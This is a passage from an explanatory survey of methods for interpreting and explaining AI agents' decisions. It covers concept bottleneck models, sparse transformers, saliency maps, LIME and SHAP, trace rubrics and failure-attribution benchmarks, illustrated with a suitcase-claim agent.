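Each bracket can be treated as one input's contribution. Suppose the estimated chance of payment starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after the photo and rises to 0.6 after the message. The photo then contributed −0.3 and the message +0.4. But these contributions depend on the order of the inputs. If the message had come first, it might have raised the estimate to 0.8, and the photo's contribution would then have been −0.2.

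Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, avoid a fixed order. Their model diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, genetic data, clinical assessments and laboratory samples. If a patient lacks one of these, the model generates a substitute from the others and marks it as generated. Eleven branches then each make a prediction: one branch per kind of data, one per pair and one for everything together. The final probability is a weighted sum,

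p = Σ_b w_b p_b

where p_b is the prediction of branch b and w_b its weight, which is higher for confident branches and for measured data. The model divides each term equally among the kinds of data that the branch covers, so the contributions add up exactly to the probability of the predicted class.

Contributions can add up exactly and still misrepresent what the model relied on. If the suitcase company used this design, the photo branch might add 0.2 to the probability of payment, the message branch 0.3 and a joint branch another 0.3. Splitting the joint contribution equally gives the photo 0.35 and the message 0.45. But if the joint branch relied only on the message, the photo's share should be 0.2. Information also passes between the kinds of data before they reach the branches, so even the branch labelled "photo" may draw on the message.

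Wan and colleagues compared the contributions in their model with those in two independently trained classifiers, and brain scans ranked first in all three. This is good evidence that brain scans are informative about Alzheimer's disease, but weaker evidence about how their model uses them. The separate branches didn't reduce accuracy. The model classified 65.7% of the Alzheimer's cases correctly, compared with 64.8% for the best alternative, and keeping only the joint branch lowered the model's figure by about three percentage points.

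MultiModN and CERD are predictors rather than agents because they turn one set of inputs into one answer without acting on it or observing what happens next. A developer chaining them into an agent would have to record where each intermediate result came from. Otherwise, the note "looks like wear" would count as text at step 4 of the suitcase run, even though it came from the photo. CERD's marks for generated data suggest a way to record this.

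Combining contributions across steps is harder. If the photo accounts for 90% of the note and the note for 80% of the refusal, the developer can't simply multiply the two and attribute 72% of the refusal to the photo. The final rule checks only whether the note says "wear" or "transit damage", so changing the photo has no effect on the refusal unless it switches the note from one to the other. To find out whether it does, the developer would have to rerun the later steps with a different photo.

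### What a concept's name can hide

A concept's value may contain more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage. The risk is greatest when f and g train together, because training then rewards f for any output that helps g reach the right answer. Suppose the company has tended to pay claims for expensive brands. The network could output a seam wear of 0.70 for an expensive case and 0.72 for a cheap one with the same seams. A tree that tests whether seam wear is above 0.71 would then decide by brand, although its text mentions only seams.

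Numerical concept scores leave plenty of room for leakage. A yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit of information, while a score between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to log2(101) ≈ 6.7 bits. Rounding each concept to yes or no limits leakage but discards real differences in degree. Leakage also makes corrections less predictable, because an employee who corrects the seam wear score erases whatever else the network encoded in it.

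The main Atari results can't show how serious leakage is in agents, since positions read from the game's memory contain no hidden information. But Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents without the layer of relations. The tree agents got worse on six of the nine games, while agents with a neural network as g got noticeably worse on only one. Apparently, a network can recompute the missing relations internally, where nobody sees them. So both the concepts and g have to be readable.

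Concepts can also be missing. If the customer's suitcase has a broken wheel, none of the three concepts can express it, and the agent will ignore the wheel unless the network encodes it in another value. Delfosse and colleagues give the maze in MsPacman as an example, because a list of objects doesn't describe where the walls are. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this loss of information to lower accuracy. Some designs therefore add an unnamed channel for whatever the concepts leave out. This can recover the accuracy, but a reader then needs to know how much of each decision passed through that channel.

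Adding concepts means more labelling. With 10,000 training photos, the three suitcase concepts would need 30,000 labels, and nobody can reliably tell a suitcase's age from a photo. Language models can label text, but this can take many queries. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier text classifier that had to query GPT-4 several times per text, which limited it to 250 texts from each dataset.

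### Language models built to be readable

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* extended the design from classifying text to writing it. The largest attempt so far may be Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they first built a labelling system with over 33,000 concepts and applied it to more than a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a concept layer just before the model's output. In simplified form, the score of a possible next token y is

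ℓ_y = Σ_i c_i (v_i · W_y) + r · W_y

Here c_i is the strength of concept i, v_i is the direction that represents it inside the model, W_y is the output weights of token y, and r is the remainder that the named concepts don't cover. Because the score is a sum, a reader can see exactly how much each concept added to it, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that the penalty from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. This evidence, which so far comes only from the model's developers, challenges Poupart and colleagues' argument that concept bottlenecks and similar designs scale badly and often reduce performance.

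The sum explains only the last step, from concepts to tokens. The concept layer has 4% of the model's parameters, and the network that computes the concepts from the text is still opaque. A person could perhaps study the sum for the token "refuse", but an agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, each with its own sum.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could still do a given task. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

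One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Early in the model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, while deleting everything else left performance intact.

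Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Because a long list dilutes this average, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Predicting a previously unknown failure makes the explanation more convincing than if it only fitted known behaviour. Similarly capable ordinary models failed in the same way.

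*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can make sense of many of the remaining weights one by one, far more often than in ordinary models.

These models are far less capable than the ones that run deployed agents. Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two ways to continue a line of code, and interpreting one circuit took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, at most about a hundredth of Steerling-8B's total. They consider such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

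Researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned mappings that translate between the two. People could then read the sparse model in place of the ordinary one.

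## Explaining a single action after the fact

If the suitcase company runs an agent whose workings nobody can read, it can still try to explain each refusal afterwards. Post-hoc methods for explaining a single decision treat the agent as a function from an input to an action. Attribution methods score each part of the input by its effect on the output, while counterfactual methods search for a changed input that would have led to a different action. For now, we assume that the suitcase agent decides in a single step from the photo and the message, without writing a note first.

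### Heat maps

A saliency map is a heat map of how much each pixel of an image mattered to an output. The cheapest version takes the photo x and the network's score S(x) for refusing, and computes the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

One backward pass through the network gives a number for every pixel: how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photo, which makes the result less speckled. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. Once a network is nearly certain that it sees wear, small changes to the seam hardly move the score, so the gradient can be close to zero at the very pixels that settled the matter. The method therefore adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to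 the photo:

E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Perturbation maps need no access to the inside of the network. A program blurs one small patch of the image, runs the network again, records how much the output changed and moves on to the next patch. For game-playing agents, a variant covers whole objects with the background colour and measures the change in the reward the agent expects. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that such edits produce screens the game could never show. The network may never have learned to respond sensibly to them.

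### LIME

LIME fits a surrogate to a single decision instead of a whole policy. It divides the photo into patches and the message into words, switches random selections of them off, and runs the agent on several hundred of the resulting variants. Then it fits a linear formula to the outputs,

g(z) = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + ... + β_K z_K

where z_k is 1 if part k is present and 0 if not. Variants close to the original count more heavily. The coefficients are the explanation. If the patch with the worn seam has a coefficient of 0.3, its presence raised the probability of refusal by about 0.3 among these variants.

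The formula can't express a rule such as "refuse if the seam is worn and the case is old", because it adds up the parts separately. It also depends on which variants the program happened to draw. In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) repeated LIME on two models that handle images and text. LIME's rankings of the image patches correlated at 0.985 between runs for CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, and at 0.706 for LXMERT, which answers questions about images.

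### Sharing credit with Shapley values

SHAP scores the parts of an input by their Shapley values. If F is the set of all parts and v(C) is the output when the agent has only the parts in C, the credit for part i is

φ_i = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

The last bracket is the change from adding part i to the parts in C. The fraction in front weights these changes as if the parts were added in a random order.

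Say the suitcase agent refuses with probability 0.2 if it has neither input, 0.6 with the photo only, 0.3 with the message only and 0.9 with both. With two parts there are only two possible orders, so each fraction is ½:

φ_photo = ½ [(0.6 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.5

φ_message = ½ [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.2

The two Shapley values add up to the whole rise of 0.7, but neither measures the effect of removing an input. Without the photo, the probability would fall by 0.6, and without the message by 0.3. These falls add up to more than 0.7 because the two inputs reinforce each other. The Shapley calculation splits their joint effect of 0.2 equally between them. To find out what would have happened without the photo, a customer needs the original four probabilities.

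The Shapley formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions at once. The credits add up to the total change, parts with identical effects get equal credit, a part that never changes anything gets none, and the credits for a mixture of two policies are the same mixture of the credits for each policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two, but any two of them make a majority, so each gets a third of the credit.

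Forty patches and words have about a trillion combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. The estimates can be very unstable. In the same tests by Qin and colleagues, the correlation between runs for SHAP's rankings of image parts was only 0.623 for CLIP and 0.155 for LXMERT.

### What replaces a missing photo

The agent always needs a photo as input, so removing the photo means replacing it with something else. The four probabilities above might have been computed using a grey rectangle as the replacement. The company could instead use photos of damaged suitcases from past claims and average the results. Many of these photos show wear, so the agent would refuse more often than with the rectangle.

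| | Grey rectangle | Photos from past claims |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with neither input | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Refusal with the photo only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with the message only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit for the photo | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Credit for the message | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The message now gets more credit than the photo, although the agent and the claim are the same. Both columns are correct, but the left compares this photo with no usable picture, while the right compares it with an ordinary picture of a damaged suitcase.

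If the company draws replacements at random, it can create combinations that never occur, such as a photo of a backpack with a message about a suitcase. Drawing them only from claims with similar messages avoids this, but then a feature that is ignored still gets credit if it is correlated with one that is used. Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that uses one feature and ignores another. In the Pong example described earlier, the opponent's paddle followed the ball almost perfectly, so this method would give the ball nearly half the credit even for an agent that looked only at the paddle.

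They also describe two self-driving cars at a junction with a sign that shows an arrow and a distance. Both turn right whenever they can see the whole sign. One follows the arrow and guesses if it is missing, while the other turns right if it can see either the arrow or the distance. For the first car, the arrow gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets nothing, whereas for the second each gets 0.25. Watching the cars on roads where every sign is complete would never show the difference. As a standard method for trained agents, Beechey and colleagues propose averaging the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits in which the known features have the same values. This requires no retraining, but it gives credit to correlated features like the ball. It also has to estimate an average for every combination of features, which is why *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement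 Learning* (2025) looks for estimates that need less computation.

### Scoring whole modalities

For an agent with several kinds of input, the company may first want to know whether the photo or the message mattered more. A model can come to rely almost entirely on one of them without losing accuracy, so ordinary tests may not reveal this reliance. MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, computes Shapley values for words and image regions and adds up their absolute values to get each modality's share of the total.

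A share of this kind differs from a net contribution. Suppose the photo scores +0.5, the price in the customer's message +0.4 and the account of the damage in the same message −0.2. The message accounts for 0.2 of the total rise of 0.7, or 29%. If the method ignores the signs, the message accounts for 0.6 out of 1.1, or 55%. The larger figure measures how much the agent reacted to the message, regardless of direction.

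LEMON gets its modality shares from a single surrogate. Like LIME, it starts by switching off random parts of the photo and the message together, but its fitting procedure adds a penalty for each modality as well as for each part. The modality penalty can remove a whole modality from the formula if that modality contributes little. Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with MM-SHAP and with DIME, an older extension of LIME, on questions about images. The deletion score in the table measures how far the output falls when a program removes the parts ranked most important first. Stability is the correlation between the rankings from repeated runs.

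| Model and method | Deletion score | Stability | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 180,900 | 61.3 |
| CLIP, MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96,000 | 9.8 |
| CLIP, LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2,700 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT, DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 263,600 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT, MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 103,600 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT, LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5,100 | 20.6 |

LEMON clearly needs far fewer calls, which matters if each one costs money. The deletion scores for CLIP are weaker evidence, since they varied between questions by more than twice the largest gap between methods. LEMON's stability is also modest, and Qin and colleagues name this as the main thing to improve.

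They also applied LEMON to a model that detects abnormalities from a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs. Over 24 cases, the X-ray had an average share of 68%, the notes 26% and the vital signs 6%. The regions highlighted in the X-rays mostly covered the areas radiologists had marked. This overlap makes the explanations plausible, but the marks show where a doctor saw the problem, and a model can reach the same diagnosis from other evidence.

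Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, look inside the network instead. Their method divides a driving system's output into the parts contributed by its camera, radar and laser scanner. It runs the network once and records each neuron's ratio of output to input. Holding these ratios fixed makes the network linear, so each sensor's signal can pass through it separately. The resulting parts add up exactly to the original output.

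Contributions that add up exactly to the output can still miss an input's effect. Suppose a neuron passes on positive totals and outputs 0 for negative ones, and it receives +3 from the camera and −4 from the radar. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. The ratio of its output to its total is also 0, so both sensors get a contribution of 0 at this neuron, even though it would have output 3 without the radar.

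### Changing the input until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the agent decides differently. The method takes the original input x, a list of permitted changes and a measure of distance d. It then searches the permitted inputs that the agent would not refuse for the x′ that minimises d(x, x′). If the agent refuses every claim above €250, a search over prices will find €250. The customer learns more from that than from a high score for the word "€300", and it reveals a rule that the agent's note about wear conceals. The explanation is also easy to check by running the agent on x′, several times if its answers vary.

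But there are usually many counterfactuals, and the nearest one may be useless. For example, adding noise too faint for a person to see may change the decision about a photo. Atrey and colleagues mention 2019 work by Olson and colleagues that instead trains a second network to generate game screens on which an Atari agent would choose a different action.

Another alternative to heat maps is to explain an action through typical cases. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that heat maps only show where an agent "looks". Their method, *ProtoX*, explains a jump in Super Mario by pointing to similar stored situations in which the agent also jumped, such as standing in front of a pipe or a hole. However, ProtoX learns these prototypes by imitating the agent, so like VIPER's trees it can be wrong wherever the imitation differs from the agent.

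### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. Such a program would highlight the seams and cracks in a suitcase photo without any information about the agent. The team devised two checks. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change drastically in both cases.

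The plain gradient and GradCAM, which computes gradients for coarse regions instead of pixels, both passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even after every layer had random weights. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone judging the map by eye could easily have taken it for a real explanation.

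*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the weight check's outcome depends on the images. It uses pictures with two objects and networks trained to recognise only one of them, so a good map has to highlight only that object. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version. The original failure therefore seems a weaker reason to reject Guided Backpropagation than it first appeared, though a map that barely changes when the weights are randomised still doesn't help find faults in a network.

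Researchers still use the check. It can rule a method out but can't establish that it is right, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent the decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new image classifier and finds that the maps change a great deal, but it goes too far in taking this as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions.

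### Stories about game agents

Saliency maps for agents raise a further problem because people use them to explain behaviour over many frames. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap, or tunnel, in the wall lets the ball through to the top rows. Maps of trained agents highlight this tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

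Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims of this kind from 11 papers. In 40 of them, researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned or was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

To test such explanations, researchers used versions of the games in which they could alter the state of play directly, avoiding the artificial screens that blurring creates. They moved the tunnel in Breakout sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too. The highlighting did not consistently follow, so at most the agent reacted to tunnels in certain places. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more strongly. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between highlighting and distance, and moving the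 enemies closer had almost no effect on the highlighting.

The third story concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which the saliency map often highlighted as strongly as the player. When the researchers changed the displayed number, the agent collected less reward, often because it died early, so the map was right that the score mattered. But the highlighting hardly differed between changes that greatly reduced the reward and changes that reduced it only a little, so it could not show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need experiments. They tested only one type of agent on two games, so we don't know how often such stories fail in general.

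### What Shapley scores cannot tell a customer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

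With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score. Suppose an agent sees only the price, refuses a €300 claim with probability 0.9, and refuses past claims with an average probability of 0.4. The price then scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A customer can't tell from this score whether a slightly lower price would have helped. The probability of refusal might rise with the price around €300 in one agent and fall in another, but the price scores 0.5 in both as long as each gives 0.9 at €300 and averages 0.4 over past claims.

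A flexible model can behave in any way near €300 and make up for it elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds for several features too. Let p be the chance that someone using only the scores correctly identifies a model in which refusals rise with the price, and q the chance for one in which they fall, each for the least favourable model. Then

p + q ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that changing it would have no effect.

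Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on real data. They used five datasets of numerical records and three of images, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both at predicting the direction of a change and at finding the features to which the output was sensitive. On the numerical data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. None of the methods was much use on images, but that test changed one pixel at a time, which is finer detail than anyone would use to explain a suitcase photo.

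Their remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model. For ten features and a model whose output does not change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For the suitcase agent, trying a dozen prices would probably be enough.

### A correct score at step 4

A feature can determine an action without affecting the result. In an example by Beechey and colleagues, an arrow at a junction determines which way the agent turns, but both roads are equally short, so the arrow gets credit for the turn and none for the length of the journey. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values for agents confused influence on actions with influence on outcomes, and that none of them explained outcomes. Their own method can also divide the expected reward among the features. The evidence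 for it so far consists mainly of small worked problems, and the team's earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), reports explanations "matching and supplementing human intuition". Agreement with intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether the scores would help anyone predict an unfamiliar agent.

Even a score for the outcome starts from the current state, which already contains the results of earlier steps. Suppose the suitcase agent again writes its note at step 1, then decides at step 4 from the note alone. If the company draws replacements for the photo and the note independently, the photo scores zero for the refusal and the note gets all the credit. If it draws them only from matching claims, the photo shares the credit, because the agent wrote the note from it. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the seam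 was worn or the agent mistook a strap's shadow for wear. A customer who saw only the photo's zero score would have no reason to send a better one.

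## Explaining a whole run after the fact

A score for the refusal at step 4 cannot show that the agent misread the photo at step 1, so the company has to look at several steps together. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly searched for the moments or habits that determine the reward. A language-model agent also leaves a written trace, which a person or a second model can read to look for the mistake.

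### Picking out the moments that matter

A game-playing agent can make thousands of moves in one game, far more than anyone wants to watch. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, reduces its play to a few short clips. The method rates each state by how much the choice of action matters there:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. The clips show the highest-rated states and the moves before and after them. In Pong, most clips would probably show the ball reaching the paddle. VIPER weights its training data in nearly the same way.

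A high rating means that a lot is at stake, whether or not the agent made a mistake. If the company had trained the suitcase agent by reinforcement learning, step 4, where the agent chooses between refusing and paying, would probably have received the highest rating. The agent was right to open the photo at step 1 and went wrong only in interpreting it, so a summary could easily leave that step out. The ratings also depend on the agent's estimates. An agent that has never learned that a state is dangerous will expect about the same reward from every action there, so the summary will skip the state a supervisor most needs to see.

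StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead changes the agent's actions during the run. It trains a second network to choose, at each step, whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. This network learns to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the final reward close to the original, and the steps it leaves alone are the decisive ones. These results are better evidence than the agent's own estimates, but training the second network takes many reruns. A game simulator can provide them, but a claims department would first have to build a simulator of its customers.

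### Which goal a behaviour serves

Many agents pursue several goals through a single reward that adds them together. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the goals apart. The agent learns a separate value for each, and the values add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q_1(s, a) + ... + Q_n(s, a)

Suppose the suitcase agent loses one point for every euro it pays out and also loses points for complaints. It expects to lose 200 points if it pays, all for the money, and 40 if it refuses, all for complaints. Refusing is better by 160 points, entirely because of the money. The company might conclude that complaints should count for more. But developers have to plan for this method before training, because an agent that learns only the total has no separate estimates for money and complaints.

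In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) ask which of an agent's recurring behaviours help with which goal. They study simulated robots with two goals each, such as speed and saving energy, and weights w_1 and w_2 that set how much each goal counts. They record 25 runs of the trained agent, cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 time steps, and use a clustering algorithm to group similar pieces. They train a smaller agent to imitate the original using all the pieces, then retrain it several times, leaving out a different group each time. If leaving out a group lowers the reward for one goal, that group probably helped with that goal.

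For the half-cheetah, with both goals weighted equally, the imitations earned the following rewards:

| Training data | Speed | Saving energy |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out group 0 raised the speed reward by 34% and lowered the energy reward by 15%. Frames from the runs fit this result, since the robot takes small, slow hops in group 0 and long, fast strides in group 2. However, the robot also takes fast strides in group 1, and leaving that group out made the robot faster, which this explanation would not predict.

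Rajapakse and colleagues find the habits that shift the balance between goals by calculating |w_1 ΔR_1 − w_2 ΔR_2|, where ΔR_i is the relative loss of reward for goal i. Group 0 scores about 0.24. The score is low when both goals lose reward equally, even if the habit is important. For example, a four-legged robot whose goals were to move along two perpendicular axes had a group of fast diagonal movements. Leaving that group out reduced the reward for each goal by about 13% to 14%, but the group scored only 0.004.

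The explanation describes the imitations, which sometimes differ considerably from the original agent. On a swimming robot, the imitation trained on all groups earned 23% less than the original for the first goal at equal weights, and 36% more at another setting. Many of the effects that TREX attributes to single groups are no larger than these differences.

### Checking a trace for known faults

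For the airline and web tasks discussed earlier, Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 check each trace against six rubrics, or written criteria. GPT-5 flagged the airline runs as follows:

| Rubric | What counts as a violation | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Actions don't fit the task | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Plan adherence | The agent loses track of its plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
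| Tool correctness | A tool call is invalid | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| Tool choice | The agent picks an unsuitable tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| State tracking | The agent's picture of the case is inconsistent | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Error recovery | The agent misses an error or fails to recover | 68.4% | 67.7% |

Only state tracking clearly separates failed runs from successful ones. These rates imply that 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones had a state-tracking violation, though these counts differ from the paper's own table of runs. A run with a violation was 49% less likely to succeed than one without.

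A gap at least this unusual would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers looked at six rubrics. Poor state tracking may cause failures, but difficult cases could cause both the poor tracking and the failures. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempt more complex calls make small mistakes and recover from them.

On the web tasks, where the agent ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 flagged the choice of tool as wrong in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues treat a wrong choice of tool as a hard blocker, but 15 flags placed at random among the 33 runs would miss both successes 29% of the time. The paper gives the agent's accuracy as 17.39%, although two successes in 33 runs would be 6%.

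They then fitted a simple model that predicts success on the airline tasks from the six flags and applied SHAP to it. Intent alignment had the most influence on the predictions, followed by state tracking. SHAP scores can summarise many runs, but they explain the fitted model and cannot show why a particular run failed.

For individual runs, Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains an explanation, the evidence behind it and an indication of how far to trust it. For the suitcase claim, the explanation could be "refused because the note on the photo says wear", and the evidence would be the photo, the message, the claims policy and the note. The third part could be a state-tracking flag, raised because the note contradicts the customer's account, and the result of rerunning the claim.

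A supervisor with this packet would at least know that the agent had ignored a contradiction. The flag doesn't show whether the note or the customer is right, so somebody still has to look at the photo. The paper's evidence comes from the flags, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the packets help people.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the step or component that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by imagining a replay. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action at step t, replace it with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result τ^(t). The mistake is decisive if this turns failure into success, and the earliest decisive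 mistake counts as the cause:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0 }

In the suitcase run, correcting the note at step 1 to "cracked in transit" leads to a payment of €200. Replacing the refusal at step 4 with a payment of €200 would also give the right outcome, but the mistake at step 1 is decisive under the definition because it comes first. The look-ups at steps 2 and 3 need no correction, although one could argue that the agent should have noticed the contradiction when it read the message.

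Adjusting later actions matters when a run contains several mistakes. Suppose the agent had also misread the claims policy at step 3 and thought the limit was €100. If the company corrected only step 1 and let the agent continue, the agent would wrongly pay €100. If it corrected only step 3, the agent would still refuse the claim. The only single correction that works is at step 4, so a plain rerun would attribute the failure to the final action rather than to the two earlier misreadings. The definition avoids this by correcting the later steps as well, but someone then has to know what the correct steps would have been. The result also no longer shows what the agent itself would have done.

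Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of systems in which several language-model agents take turns. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs to label the mistake behind each failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them. The paper says they chose the most severe mistake, which may not be the earliest one.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the responsible agent and step. It did this in one of three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows how often it was right when it was not given the correct answer to the original task.

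| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once was clearly the best way to find the agent. On the automatically generated systems, whose runs had at most ten steps, all three methods found the right step less often than guessing would. When the methods were given the correct answer to the task, the best step score on these systems rose to 25.5%. The best methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%, averaged over both kinds of system, with and without that answer.

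The hand-built system's logs ran to as many as 130 steps, and in the longest ones GPT-4o almost never found the exact step. But when it was given the whole log, it came within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, which would leave a person much less to read. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault overall. A company might therefore learn which part of its system to improve even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any single run.

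These scores come from an early stage of the field and are weak evidence about current models. OpenAI's o1, a later model that reasons before it answers, found 13.8% of the steps in the hand-built system when it went through each run one step at a time, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, another benchmark for failures in multi-agent systems.

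### Explaining runs that did not fail

A company may also want to know why an agent did its job properly or refused a dangerous request. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 runs in which an agent carried out its task, did something harmful or refused to do something harmful. For each run, they marked one earlier item, such as a user's instruction, a tool result or an entry in memory, as the main cause of the behaviour.

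They tested two simple methods, which both use the probability that a language model gives to the text y of the behaviour. The incremental method reveals the earlier items c_1, c_2 and so on one at a time and credits each with the change it brings:

s_i = log p(y | c_1, ..., c_i) − log p(y | c_1, ..., c_{i−1})

The leave-one-out method starts with the full record τ and removes one item. Its score is the resulting fall in log-probability, averaged over the |y| tokens of the behaviour:

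s_i = [ log p(y | τ) − log p(y | τ without c_i) ] / |y|

The table shows how often each method ranked the marked cause first. The last column shows how often the marked cause was the item immediately before the behaviour, which is how often a rule that always picks that item would be right.

| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the previous item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out its task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
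| Did something harmful | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refused | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All runs | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

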